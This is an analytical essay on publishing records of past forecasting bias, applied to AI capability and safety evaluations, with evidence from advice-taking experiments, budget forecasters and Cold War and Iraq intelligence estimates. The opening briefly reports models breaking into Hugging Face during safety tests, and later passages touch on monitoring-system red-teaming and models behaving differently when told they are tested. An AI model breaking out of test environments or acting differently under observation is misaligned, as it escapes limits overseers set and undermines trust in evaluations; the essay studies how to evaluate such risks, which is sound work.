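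During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a platform for sharing AI models. Whoever approved the tests had judged, at least implicitly, that the precautions were adequate for those models, and that judgment was too reassuring. The incident is weaker evidence about decisions to release models, because it happened before release.

An auditor should not count every incident as a separate error. All four of Anthropic's cases happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, so they are closer to one misjudgment than to four.

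### The one-sided evidence problem

All of these incidents are evidence against judgments that a system or a test was safe. People rarely announce that a test environment held up better than expected, or that a model would have been harmless without its strict safeguards.

Suppose an evaluator tests 40 models, flags ten as dangerous and clears 30. The ten flagged models get safeguards, so nobody learns what they would have done without them. Three of the cleared models later prove dangerous. The only errors on the evaluator's record are therefore the three models it wrongly cleared, which makes it seem too quick to clear models.

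Now suppose that six of the ten flagged models were harmless. The evaluator raised six false alarms and missed three dangerous models, so it erred more often toward alarm, although the record shows errors only toward reassurance. Suppose also that critics who see only the three misses persuade the evaluator to flag models more readily, and that the next 40 models include the same number of dangerous ones as before.

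| | First 40 models | Next 40 models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and dangerous | 4 | 6 |
| Flagged but harmless (nobody sees this) | 6 | 14 |
| Cleared but dangerous | 3 | 1 |
| Cleared and harmless | 27 | 19 |
| Errors on the record | 3 | 1 |
| Actual errors | 9 | 15 |

The record improves from three errors to one, although the actual number of errors has risen from nine to 15. The change prevents two misses but adds eight false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. But the record shows only the drop in misses, so the evaluator can keep improving its record by flagging more models until it flags every one.

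Real audits can have the same defect. On four of their six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt, so they would have missed cases where the model matched a wrong answer key or a grader was too generous. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from experts, the model's score rose from 47% to 79%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The average number of right answers fell slightly, from about 96 to 91, so the whole rise came from removing questions. Many of the removals may well have been justified, but the condensed matter result is better evidence because that audit wasn't limited to questions the model had failed.

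### Planned re-testing

An evaluator can correct the record by committing in advance to re-test the models it flags. A second team that doesn't know the first verdict would test a preserved copy of each model in isolation, without the safeguards added later. The evaluator would set the tools and budget beforehand and publish every result.

The second team should also re-test a random sample of the cleared models. Otherwise the evaluator would find false alarms through tests but wrongly cleared models through accidents, which is a very different standard. In the example, re-testing all ten flagged models might reveal the six false alarms. A random sample of ten of the 30 cleared models would contain, on average, one of the three dangerous ones, and the evaluator would multiply the number it found by three to estimate the total.

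Ten flagged models are still too few for a precise correction. If six of them prove harmless, the 95% confidence interval for the evaluator's long-run rate of false alarms among flagged models runs from about 26% to 88%. To narrow it, several evaluators would have to pool their results, or one would have to continue for years, and by then the models and the tests would have changed.

A second test can also be wrong. If the second team can't get a flagged model to do anything dangerous, the model may be harmless, or the team may not be good enough at eliciting the behavior. The second team needs at least as much time and computing power as the first one had. If the danger is that a model would help an inexperienced person, a controlled trial like Active Site's is a better check than another written test, though it is slower and covers only the tasks its designers choose.

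METR re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Developers could solve this for themselves by keeping copies of old models, but outside evaluators would need permission to use them. Each METR evaluation also takes at least one or two weeks, so re-testing old models takes time away from testing new ones.

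### Where a record is feasible now

Evaluators could already publish a useful bias record for measurements of capability on a fixed set of tasks. METR keeps a dated log of changes and makes its data public. It could add the signed error of each earlier figure, the reason for the change, and whether the model was among the strongest at the time. For now, the record should list these errors separately rather than combine them into a single correction. The January and March revisions moved the figures for recent models in opposite directions, so a single correction would have misled readers within five weeks.

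Methods of detecting hidden behaviour could also have a record. Planted-property tests measure a method's rates of misses and false alarms, and organisers can repeat them with new models at any time. The rates would describe the method under test conditions, and readers would have to judge how far they apply to properties that nobody planted.

Evaluators can keep only a partial record of bias in tests of how a model behaves. They can run the same test with and without telling the model that it is a test, and publish the difference. That would show the direction of one important bias, but not how the model behaves when it is sure that nobody is testing it.

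No one can yet compile a meaningful record of bias in judgments that the risk of catastrophe is low, because events rarely show whether those judgments were right and outsiders often have too little information to assess them another way. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

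A developer can still record its corrections to the evidence behind such a verdict. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic added a note that it had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system to look for weaknesses. The original wording had made the testing sound more thorough than it was. If developers recorded whether each correction weakened or strengthened the evidence for safety, readers could see whether developers usually overstated that evidence, even without a catastrophe to settle the verdict itself.

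## What readers do with a stated bias

The fourth premise is that readers who know of an error make better decisions. An accurate bias record can still do no good, because it may not affect the reader's decision or the reader may misuse it. The possible gain can be calculated, but the actual gain depends on how people treat advice from a source they have seen make mistakes.

### When a record changes a decision

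Suppose a regulator orders extra safeguards whenever the chance that a model has a dangerous capability exceeds 20%. That threshold makes sense if missing a dangerous model is four times as bad as burdening a harmless one. An evaluator puts the chance for a new model at 15%, so the regulator would normally not order the safeguards. But the evaluator gave the same 15% to 40 earlier models, and ten of them turned out to have the capability. If the new model resembles those, the chance is about 25% and the regulator should order them.

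If a needless order counts as one unit of harm and a missed dangerous model as four, doing nothing about 100 such models causes 100 units of harm, because 25 of them are dangerous. Ordering safeguards for all of them causes 75 units, because 75 are harmless. The record therefore reduces harm by 25 units.

For most other ratings, the same record would save nothing. The table is based on the assumption that the evaluator always understates the odds (the chance that a model is dangerous divided by the chance that it isn't) by the same proportion.

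| Evaluator's figure | Corrected figure | Decision without the record | Decision with the record | Harm avoided per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | Do nothing | Do nothing | 0 |
| 10% | 17% | Do nothing | Do nothing | 0 |
| 15% | 25% | Do nothing | Act | 25 |
| 19% | 31% | Do nothing | Act | 54 |
| 30% | 45% | Act | Act | 0 |

The record changes the decision only when the evaluator's figure is between about 12% and 20%. Below that range, even the corrected figure is too low to justify safeguards, and above it the regulator would act anyway. If the evaluator's past figures had been too high instead, the record would matter only for figures somewhat above 20%. The record would have no value if the law left the regulator no choice or if the developer had already added the safeguards.

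An outdated record can do harm. If the evaluator has since fixed its methods and 15% is now right, acting on 100 models results in a loss of 85 units, compared with 60 for doing nothing. The extra loss of 25 units equals the gain from correcting when the bias persists, so the regulator should apply this correction only if the bias is more likely than not to have lasted. Ordering more tests may be better than either choice when the estimate is this close to the threshold.

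A reader's correction can also be too small to change a decision. Suppose a regulator acts only at 20% or above, and the record supports raising a forecast from 15% to 25%. A regulator who raises it less than halfway stays below 20% and makes the same decision as one who never saw the record.

### How people weigh advice

Experiments on advice suggest that small adjustments are normal. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them an adviser's estimate and let them revise their own. Researchers usually summarise the revision as

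weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 1850, sees advice of 1900 and settles on 1865 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. The right weight depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person advised, which is unclear in many experiments. Yaniv and Kleinberger's design lets researchers calculate the right weight, and the thesis chapter *Context of advice* notes that their participants gave advice less weight than they should have.

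If a regulator gave a bias record a weight of 0.3, the 15% estimate would rise only to 18%. The comparison with the participants is loose, because they were defending their own guesses and a regulator may have no independent view of the model. But officials who have already announced that a model is safe are in much the same position as a participant who has committed to a guess of 1850.

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that participants formed opinions of an adviser quickly, and that advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. An evaluator that publishes its errors and then improves may therefore keep a bad reputation for longer than it deserves.

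Distrusting a biased source is a poor substitute for correcting its estimates. Suppose an evaluator gives half of all models a 15% chance of being dangerous and the other half a 5% chance, when the true frequencies are 25% and 9%. If regulators act only above a threshold between 17% and 25%, one who ignores the evaluator and relies on the overall frequency of 17% never acts, and so misses as many dangerous models as one who believes every rating.

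These experiments are about advisers' accuracy, though, so they don't show whether people would notice that an adviser like Ames always errs in the same direction or would treat such an adviser as just inaccurate.

### When the adviser is an algorithm

Some sources with a bias record will be AI systems, and people may react more harshly to a machine's mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with more than 2,000 participants. In some studies, participants predicted business students' performance from their applications, and in others, US states' ranks by number of departing airline passengers. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and errors. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own.

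Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

This is a serious problem for publishing records, because a bias record is a list of mistakes. If an automated forecaster publishes one and human forecasters don't, readers may switch to the humans even when they are less accurate. Publishing both records side by side would be fairer, but many of these participants had seen both sets of forecasts and still avoided the more accurate one.

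Later research limits the finding. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that members of the public followed numerical advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the earlier finding because participants were not first shown the algorithm's errors. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger and colleagues, 2021) found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers whose performance they hadn't seen, but relied less on the algorithm once they had seen both make errors. The difference disappeared when the algorithm visibly improved over time, which is a good reason for a record to show the date of each error and not only an average.

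Experience in forecasting did not help people use the advice. Logg and colleagues repeated the test with national security professionals who regularly made forecasts. The professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result. Of the participants in these experiments, they are probably the most like the officials who would read a bias record.

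### Disclosed motives and disclosed errors

Far more research exists on disclosing conflicts of interest, because nearly every policy on such conflicts includes disclosure (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, *The Limits of Transparency*). The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). The experimenters divided 147 participants into estimators, who guessed the value of a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance, and advisers, who could examine the jar closely. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. The experimenters told only some of the estimators about this conflict.

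Conflicted advisers suggested about $20 on average when the conflict was secret and about $24 when estimators knew about it. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.70 more, which was less than the $4 of extra exaggeration. The average guess was about $16.80 without disclosure and $18.10 with it, so disclosure moved guesses in the direction the advisers wanted.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the exaggeration. Advisers may raise the figure to offset the discount that a warned reader will apply, and they may also feel morally free to mislead someone who has had fair warning. The researchers tested both explanations in a second paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). They also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice together was a partial remedy.

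Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Estimators can easily discount a figure they know to be a lie, but professional bias is usually harder to spot. Reputation may matter more than disclosure. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used jars of coins, but their advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

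Unlike these disclosures, a bias record gives readers the size of the error as well as its direction, which should help them correct for it. Estimators in the coin experiment who learned of the conflict knew that the advice was probably too high but not by how much, which is probably part of why they discounted it too little. A regulator who reads that ten of 40 models rated at 15% were dangerous knows that the ratings were too low and by how much.

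The moral excuse also seems weaker for a source with a record. Disclosing a conflict of interest can feel like settling the matter, but an auditor will add the next exaggeration to the record. The strategic motive remains, because an evaluator who expects readers to add ten points has a reason to subtract ten first. So the coin experiment is fairly good evidence that readers adjust too little even when they know the direction of a bias, but weaker evidence that publishing past errors makes a source more biased.

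### Weather forecasts and false alarms

People have more practice judging weather forecasts than any other kind, and many already adjust them. For *Communicating forecast uncertainty* (2010), Susan Joslyn and Sonia Savelli surveyed residents of the north-western United States about what weather they would expect after various forecasts. Respondents expected a range of outcomes rather than the single figure given, and when a forecast was extreme, they tended to expect something milder.

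Readers of AI forecasts probably do the same. A legislator who assumes that technology companies exaggerate will already have lowered their forecasts, and should raise the estimate again if a record shows that those forecasts were unbiased. A record can therefore be useful even when it finds no bias. But if the record shows exaggeration, the legislator may already have allowed for it and could easily subtract it twice.

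False alarms matter to AI evaluators because cautious evaluators will raise many of them. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads. If they didn't pay and the temperature fell below freezing, they lost much more than the salting would have cost. A decision aid recommended salting on some nights, and the researchers varied how often its advice was a false alarm.

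Participants made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both.

The task closely resembles the regulator's. The results suggest that an evaluator gains little by withholding a few borderline warnings to protect its reputation, and more by giving a probability with each warning. But the participants learned the outcome every time, and a regulator who orders safeguards rarely learns whether they were needed. Trust in an AI evaluator may therefore depend more on famous cases than on any observable rate.

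### Three bodies that publish their errors

Some official economic forecasters have published their errors for years, and their readers have much more at stake than a bonus. The table gives each error as the forecast minus the outcome.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Direction of the error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Budget Office | Deficit, 1985–2024 | Too high about two-thirds of the time | +0.2% of GDP on average |
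| US Congressional Budget Office | Revenue, 1983–2024 | Too high about as often as too low | 6% on average, ignoring sign |
| US Congressional Budget Office | Revenue, 2025 | Too low | −$334 billion, or −6% |
| UK Office for Budget Responsibility | Borrowing in 2024–25, one year ahead | Too low | −£65 billion |
| UK Office for Budget Responsibility | Borrowing in 2024–25, two years ahead | Too low | −£66 billion |
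| International Monetary Fund | Forecasts in its largest lending programmes | Too optimistic | Varies by case |

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes budget projections for Congress and reviews their accuracy itself every year. Anyone can check the results, because its data and the actual revenue and spending figures are public. According to CBO (2026), its deficit projections miss by an average of 1.1% of GDP, ignoring direction. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that its overestimates averaged about 1% of GDP and its rarer underestimates nearly 1.4%. A reader who lowered every projection by the average bias of 0.2% of GDP would have reduced the average miss only from 1.1% to a little over 1%.

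The scoring rules make a bigger difference. The CBO adjusts its projections for laws passed later, but it counts the effects of most later decisions by the administration as its own errors. The 2025 projection assumed that tariffs would stay the same, but the administration raised them sharply. Leaving out customs duties cuts the overestimate of that year's deficit from $214 billion to $95 billion.

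Readers have used this record in very different ways. RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) complains that the CBO has repeatedly underestimated revenue, and cites the average error of 6%. But that average measures the size of the errors, not their direction, and the CBO had overestimated revenue about as often as it underestimated it. *Scoring the Score Keepers*, from the campaign group OpenTheBooks, reports the same 6% correctly. It accepts that the CBO's routine forecasts are generally reliable and criticizes its estimates for a few major laws. Both pieces are critical of the CBO, so hostility alone doesn't explain the mistake. Printing the average signed error beside the average size would make the two harder to confuse.

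CBO's *Economic Forecasting Record* (2023) reports the average error separately from measures of accuracy, and calls a forecast without bias "centered". It also compares CBO's forecasts with those of the administration and about 50 private forecasters, which helps readers distinguish CBO's own mistakes from surprises that forecasters generally missed.

**The Office for Budget Responsibility.** The OBR makes the British government's official forecasts, and the law requires it to assess their accuracy every year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) finds that both its one-year and two-year forecasts put borrowing in 2024–25 more than 40% too low. (The OBR subtracts the forecast from the outcome, so its signs are the reverse of those in the table.) The one-year forecast was too low by £65 billion, or 2.2% of GDP, and the average outside forecast was also far too low, by 1.8% of GDP. About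 £26 billion of the OBR's one-year error came from spending decisions that the government made after the forecast.

The broadcaster GB News was less careful. Its article *Rachel Reeves under pressure as UK borrowing £60BILLION higher than first thought* (Sledge, 2026) called the errors a "blunder", even though the government's own decisions caused part of the gap.

The OBR gives the best evidence that publishing errors changes how a forecaster works. In March 2022 it assumed that the indirect effects of higher energy prices would add a further 25% to the direct effect on inflation. A year later it reviewed this, concluded that the true figure was closer to 50%, and changed the assumption. It also lowered its forecasts of alcohol and tobacco consumption after overestimating revenue from the taxes on them. In the June report it identifies a consistent underestimate of insurance premium tax,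 the kind of narrow bias a bias record is meant to find, and says it will look for a better way to forecast the tax. A constant correction would not have fixed the OBR's growth forecasts, which were too high in March 2023, too low in March 2024 and too high again that October.

The OBR took much longer to revise its productivity forecasts. Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025) compares earlier OBR forecasts with actual productivity and finds that, outside the pandemic, the OBR last made a big change to its medium-term view in 2017. IPPR's *Navigating in the fog* granted that the forecasts had often been too optimistic but argued against lowering them. It attributed part of the past error to low investment, austerity and the pandemic, and noted that the latest data matched the OBR's expectations. The OBR lowered the forecast anyway in November 2025. Moore reports in *OBR Cuts UK GDP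 And Productivity Growth Forecast* that the OBR now expects trend growth of 0.7% in 2026, rising to 1% in 2030.

Everyone in this dispute could see the record, but they disagreed about whether the causes of the errors had ended, which the record could not show. It is also difficult to attribute the change to publishing the errors, since the OBR had been publishing them for most of its existence.

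The OBR has kept its position despite publishing its mistakes. After a nine-month inquiry, Parliament's Treasury Committee rejected calls for fundamental reform and asked for an additional ten-year forecast (*Don't shoot the messenger*, 2026). It also warned politicians not to blame the forecaster for difficult decisions. This is mild evidence against the fear that readers will abandon any source that admits errors, though the OBR is hard to abandon because the government's budget rules depend on its forecasts.

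**The International Monetary Fund (IMF)** lends to countries in crisis and forecasts how their economies will do under the loan's conditions. Its Independent Evaluation Office, which is separate from the staff who make the forecasts, is the closest of the three to an auditor. In 2014 the office found that short-term forecasts in most lending programmes were unbiased, but those for high-profile countries with exceptionally large loans tended to be optimistic. The office's director, Moises Schwartz, wrote that the IMF had procedures for learning from past errors but did not always use them fully.

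Ten years later, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined the largest loans again. *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (2024) reports that the forecasts still had an optimistic bias, even though the 2014 finding had been public the whole time. Anyone who had corrected the forecasts for that bias over the decade would have moved them in the right direction, but its persistence was a bad sign for the IMF's own learning.

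This is probably because these forecasts are part of a negotiation. A large loan requires evidence that the country can repay its debts, and a gloomy forecast would undermine that evidence. The Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns on the IMF, emphasises political pressure over the policy in *New Independent Evaluation Office findings expose political pressures and over-optimism* (2025). An AI developer that can release a model only after a reassuring evaluation has a similar incentive, so publishing a record of past bias may change its evaluations less than it changed the OBR's tax forecasts.

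Readers would also have been wrong to treat all IMF forecasts as optimistic. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Quality of IMF Forecasts* shows that studies relying heavily on the 1990s and early 2000s tend to find optimism in the IMF's growth forecasts, but that the conclusion changes with the period studied. Correcting for optimism was sound only for the narrow group of large loans.

These bodies provide much better evidence about forecasters than about readers. When a member of the House of Lords asked in March for the British government's assessment of the OBR's accuracy, HM Treasury's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) referred to the OBR's own annual evaluation. None of the three cases documents a minister or legislator who adjusted the next forecast by a published error and made a better decision.

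### A record or a corrected forecast

If readers adjust too little, the source or an auditor could correct the figure for them. In the opening example, the evaluator would publish 25% and the regulator would act on that figure. Some governments already do this for construction projects, adding a mandatory uplift to budgets because past projects ran over budget.

*Improving forecasting accuracy at the OBR* proposes a similar correction for forecasts of the British economy. It reports that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has made large systematic errors since 2010, and proposes a method that corrects forecasts after an unexpected shift, even if the forecaster can't quickly update its main model. The corrected productivity forecasts were more accurate than the OBR's. Unlike a correction based on a long historical average, such a method can respond when a bias changes direction.

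However, a fast correction depends on reliable outcome data. IPPR notes that before the pandemic, statisticians typically revised their estimate of a year's productivity growth by about 0.6 percentage points over the following three years. When trend growth is about 1%, a correction based on the first published figures may reflect an error in the data rather than in the forecast. METR has also revised its time horizons, so anyone who corrects AI evaluations faces the same problem.

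A corrected figure also hides the judgment that the old bias will continue. The IPPR and the OBR could argue about productivity because both could see the past errors. A regulator who receives only "25%" can't tell whether the correction was based on 40 similar models or four old ones.

The best arrangement is probably to print the original and corrected figures together, as Bright Line Watch does, and add the record of past bias underneath. Cain and colleagues found in 2011 experiments that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it beside unbiased advice. A reader who sees "15%, or 25% after correction" is in a similar position, provided the correction is sound. It may also help to give readers some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its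 forecasts, even slightly. An evaluator could let readers choose how much of the past bias to assume still applies, and show how the estimate changes. If there are too few past cases to support any correction, the evaluator should print only the list of cases.

This recommendation combines results from different experiments, none of which compared a signed record with a corrected forecast. Most participants were students or members of the public making low-stakes guesses about coins, dates or road salt. None were officials deciding what to do about an AI system. Such officials would work in teams, take legal advice and hear objections from the developer, which might make them more careful with a record or give them more reasons to ignore it.

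Planted-property tests would allow a direct trial, because the organisers know which models are dangerous. They could give officials evaluation reports, each randomly assigned to include no record, the list of past errors, a corrected figure or both figures. The officials would decide whether to order safeguards, and the organisers would count how often they missed a dangerous model or ordered safeguards needlessly. If each official made one decision, the trial would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 50% to 70%. Few governments have that many officials working on AI evaluations, so each official would have to judge several models, without learning the answers until the end.

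## Overcorrection

People in the experiments on advice usually adjusted too little, but readers and forecasters can also adjust too much. Overcorrection is an adjustment for past bias that is too large or no longer appropriate, and so causes an error in the opposite direction. It happens when the bias has already shrunk or reversed, when part of the measured bias was due to chance, or when two people unknowingly correct for the same bias. Some historians and official inquiries also suspect that exposing an error can lead to the opposite error. If they are right, publishing a bias record could make the next estimates worse.

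### When the bias has changed

Suppose an evaluator's scores used to run 10 points too low, so a reader adds 10 to each new score. If the scores now run only 4 points too low, the corrected ones are 6 points too high, and the reader would have done better to leave them alone. With an old bias of b and a present bias of c,

error after full correction = c − b

Correcting for all of a past bias helps only if more than half of that bias remains. Correcting for half of it is safer, because that helps as long as more than a quarter remains.

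The reader doesn't know c, but may have some idea of the probability p that the old bias has lasted. If the alternative is that the bias has vanished, correcting for a share p of the old bias gives the smallest average squared error. If the alternative is that the bias has reversed and is just as large, the best share is 2p − 1. A reader who is 75% sure that the bias has lasted should therefore correct for three quarters of it in the first case and half in the second. A reader who is 50% sure, and fears a reversal like those in the Soviet missile estimates, should not correct at all.

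### When the bias was partly chance

Even a stable bias is hard to measure from a few cases. Suppose the true biases of different evaluators are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each evaluator's single errors scatter around its own bias with a standard deviation of 20. A reader averages four independent past errors. The average equals the true bias plus a chance component with a variance of 20² ÷ 4, or 100. If the reader corrects for a share w of the measured bias, the average squared error that remains is

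(1 − w)² × 10² + w² × 20² ÷ 4

The left-hand term is true bias that the reader failed to remove, and the right-hand term is noise that the correction added. The total is smallest when

w = 10² ÷ (10² + 20² ÷ 4) = 0.5

If the four errors average −12, the reader should add 6 points rather than the full 12, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. With only four cases, a full correction leaves an average squared error of 100, the same as no correction, while half the correction leaves 50.

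More cases justify a larger correction, but much less so if the errors are related.

| Past cases | Share to correct, independent errors | Share to correct, each pair correlated at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 38% |
| 16 | 80% | 50% |
| 100 | 96% | 55% |

The 10-point spread of true biases has to be estimated from the records of many sources, so a reader with only one record has to guess it. If sources in a field usually err in the same direction, the reader should shrink the estimate of a source's bias toward the field's average instead of zero. For example, if evaluators' estimates are generally 8 points too low and one evaluator's four errors average −20, the best estimate of that evaluator's bias is −14.

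Public inquiries tend to start from a source's worst failure, which makes overcorrection worse. If an unbiased forecaster makes ten forecasts whose errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the one furthest below the true value will be about 31 points too low on average. An investigator who studies only that forecast will wrongly conclude that the forecaster has a large bias.

### When two people correct for it

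The source of an estimate can read its own record too. If the original bias is b, the source removes a share f of it and the reader removes a share r, the remaining bias is

b × (1 − f − r)

Suppose forecasts used to run 30% too low, the source now removes 80% of that bias, and a reader who knows only the old record adjusts for 70% of the original bias. The adjusted forecasts then run 15% too high, since −30% × (1 − 0.8 − 0.7) = +15%. Neither correction was excessive by itself, since the source's alone would have left the forecasts 6% too low and the reader's alone 9% too low.

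Once the source has removed a share f, the reader's correction helps only if r is less than 2 × (1 − f), which is 40% in this example. A reader who removed only 30% would leave the forecasts 3% too high, so the tendency to adjust too little gives some protection here. The source can protect readers better by stating how much it has already corrected. Todd did roughly this by announcing that newer AI forecasts no longer reflected two habits that had made the older ones too slow.

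### Whether exposure causes a swing

Wohlstetter thought publicity made overcorrection more likely. When an error like the missile gap becomes public, he wrote, the spectacle "encourages a swing to the opposite extreme". The agencies' low forecasts of the 1960s followed the missile gap, which he thought was a reaction to an earlier mistake. In 1957 American officials privately discovered that the first Soviet test of an intercontinental missile had come earlier than they expected, and Sputnik then made their error obvious to everyone.

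The dates Garthoff gives show how this correction went wrong. The agencies had been wrong about when testing would start, and they responded by predicting that the missiles would enter service earlier, even though their original forecast for that date had been about right.

Wohlstetter ended his 1974 article by warning against a new swing from underestimates to overestimates. That November the agencies issued the first of 13 annual estimates that overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its forces. The timing fits his warning but doesn't prove that the agencies were overcorrecting, because the analysts were also extrapolating from the rapid build-up of the late 1960s.

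Missile accuracy poses the same difficulty. Garthoff suggests that the agencies overestimated it in the late 1970s "perhaps in part in overcompensation" for earlier underestimates. But he also reports that two improved Soviet missiles did better than expected in tests in late 1977 and early 1978, and he thinks these results changed the estimates. The change affected when the agencies expected a serious threat to American land-based missiles. In 1974 they expected it in 1981–85, by 1978 they had moved it up to 1980–81, and in the mid-1980s they postponed it to the early 1990s. The Soviet archives cast doubt on whether the agencies had underestimated accuracy in the first place, so any overcompensation may have been for an error that analysts only believed they had made.

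Outside critics overcorrected more than the agencies did. Team B, the panel that reviewed the estimates in 1976 and concluded that they understated the Soviet threat, predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 of its new medium bombers by 1984, but it had only 235. Garthoff finds that virtually all of the panel's criticisms were wrong, and that its corrections to specific estimates always made the threat look larger.

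### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

The strongest official support for the swing hypothesis comes from a review of American intelligence on Iraq. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, often called Robb-Silberman after its chairmen, to explain why that intelligence had been wrong about Iraqi weapons. The commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report, begins with the opposite error, an underestimate. In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated programme.

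After the 1991 Gulf War, analysts learned that Iraq had been pursuing several ways to enrich uranium and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. The Rumsfeld Commission, a panel that Congress set up to study missile threats, wrote in its *Executive Summary* (1998) that Iraq could have had a weapon in 1993–95, although it still had technical problems to solve. If so, the 1990 estimate was several years too late. The WMD Commission calls the discovery "humbling" and concludes that it had a major influence on estimates from the early 1990s onward.

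In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade. The agencies also judged that Iraq had biological weapons and probably up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. It found no stockpile of biological weapons and no substantial stockpile of chemical weapons.

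However, the two nuclear errors are more than a decade apart. If the shock of 1991 had simply pushed the estimates upward, the overestimate should have appeared within a few years. Instead, the agencies correctly judged through the mid-1990s that Iraq had not restarted the programme. In 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but could not tell whether it had begun. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a foreign policy think tank, thought the agencies' picture of Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes had been generally accurate before 2002, but that they had overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. A separate Carnegie Endowment commentary (2004) calls the public American assessments fairly reasonable until the October 2002 estimate.

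The WMD Commission attributes the 2002 error about Iraq's nuclear program mainly to a misreading of Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but Iraq almost certainly wanted them for conventional rockets. The tubes matched the size and material of those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments.

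According to the commission, the failure of 1991 still affected how analysts treated evidence. They had learned that Iraq was good at hiding things, so they required proof that it did *not* have weapons and took information that contradicted this view as a sign of further deception. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

This habit can produce a large error without anyone deciding to raise the estimate. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% chance that a programme exists and receives ten independent reports. Five are twice as likely to appear if the programme exists as if it doesn't, and the other five are twice as likely to appear if it doesn't exist. The estimate should stay at 50%, but an analyst who dismisses the five contrary reports as deception ends up at 97%. The error also takes time to build, which could explain why the overestimate came so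 long after the shock.

Lord Butler's 2004 review in Britain reached a similar conclusion. According to an article published by the CIA, it found a tendency to overcompensate for earlier nuclear assessments that the first Gulf War had shown to be too reassuring. The political scientist Robert Jervis reviews the official reports on Iraq in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) and notes that the failure led to investigations in three countries. All of these investigators started with a known failure and looked back for its causes. They were well placed to find an influence from 1991, but not to determine how often agencies make sound estimates after discovering a serious underestimate.

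### The missile threat estimates of 1995 and 1999

In the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), US intelligence agencies judged that by 2010 no new country would acquire a ballistic missile able to reach Canada or the 48 contiguous states. They thought the Taepo Dong 2, a North Korean missile then in development, might reach parts of Alaska and the westernmost Hawaiian islands.

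Some members of Congress accused the agencies of playing down the threat for political reasons. Congress's auditors objected in GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) that the agencies had stated their main judgment with complete certainty despite gaps in the evidence. Congress also required an independent review, led by former CIA director Robert Gates. The panel's report, the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), found no political bias. It criticised the estimate for neglecting Alaska and Hawaii, cruise missiles and missiles launched from ships. But it considered the case that no new intercontinental missile would appear before 2010 even stronger than the agencies had made it. China had taken more than 20 years to develop one such missile, and India more than 15 to develop a space rocket.

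Before the panel reported, Congress had already passed a law in 1996 providing for a second review, by a commission that Donald Rumsfeld, a former and future Secretary of Defense, later chaired. In July 1998 the commission unanimously concluded that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to, and that the United States might have little or no warning. Six weeks later North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong 1. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but American intelligence had not known about the third stage.

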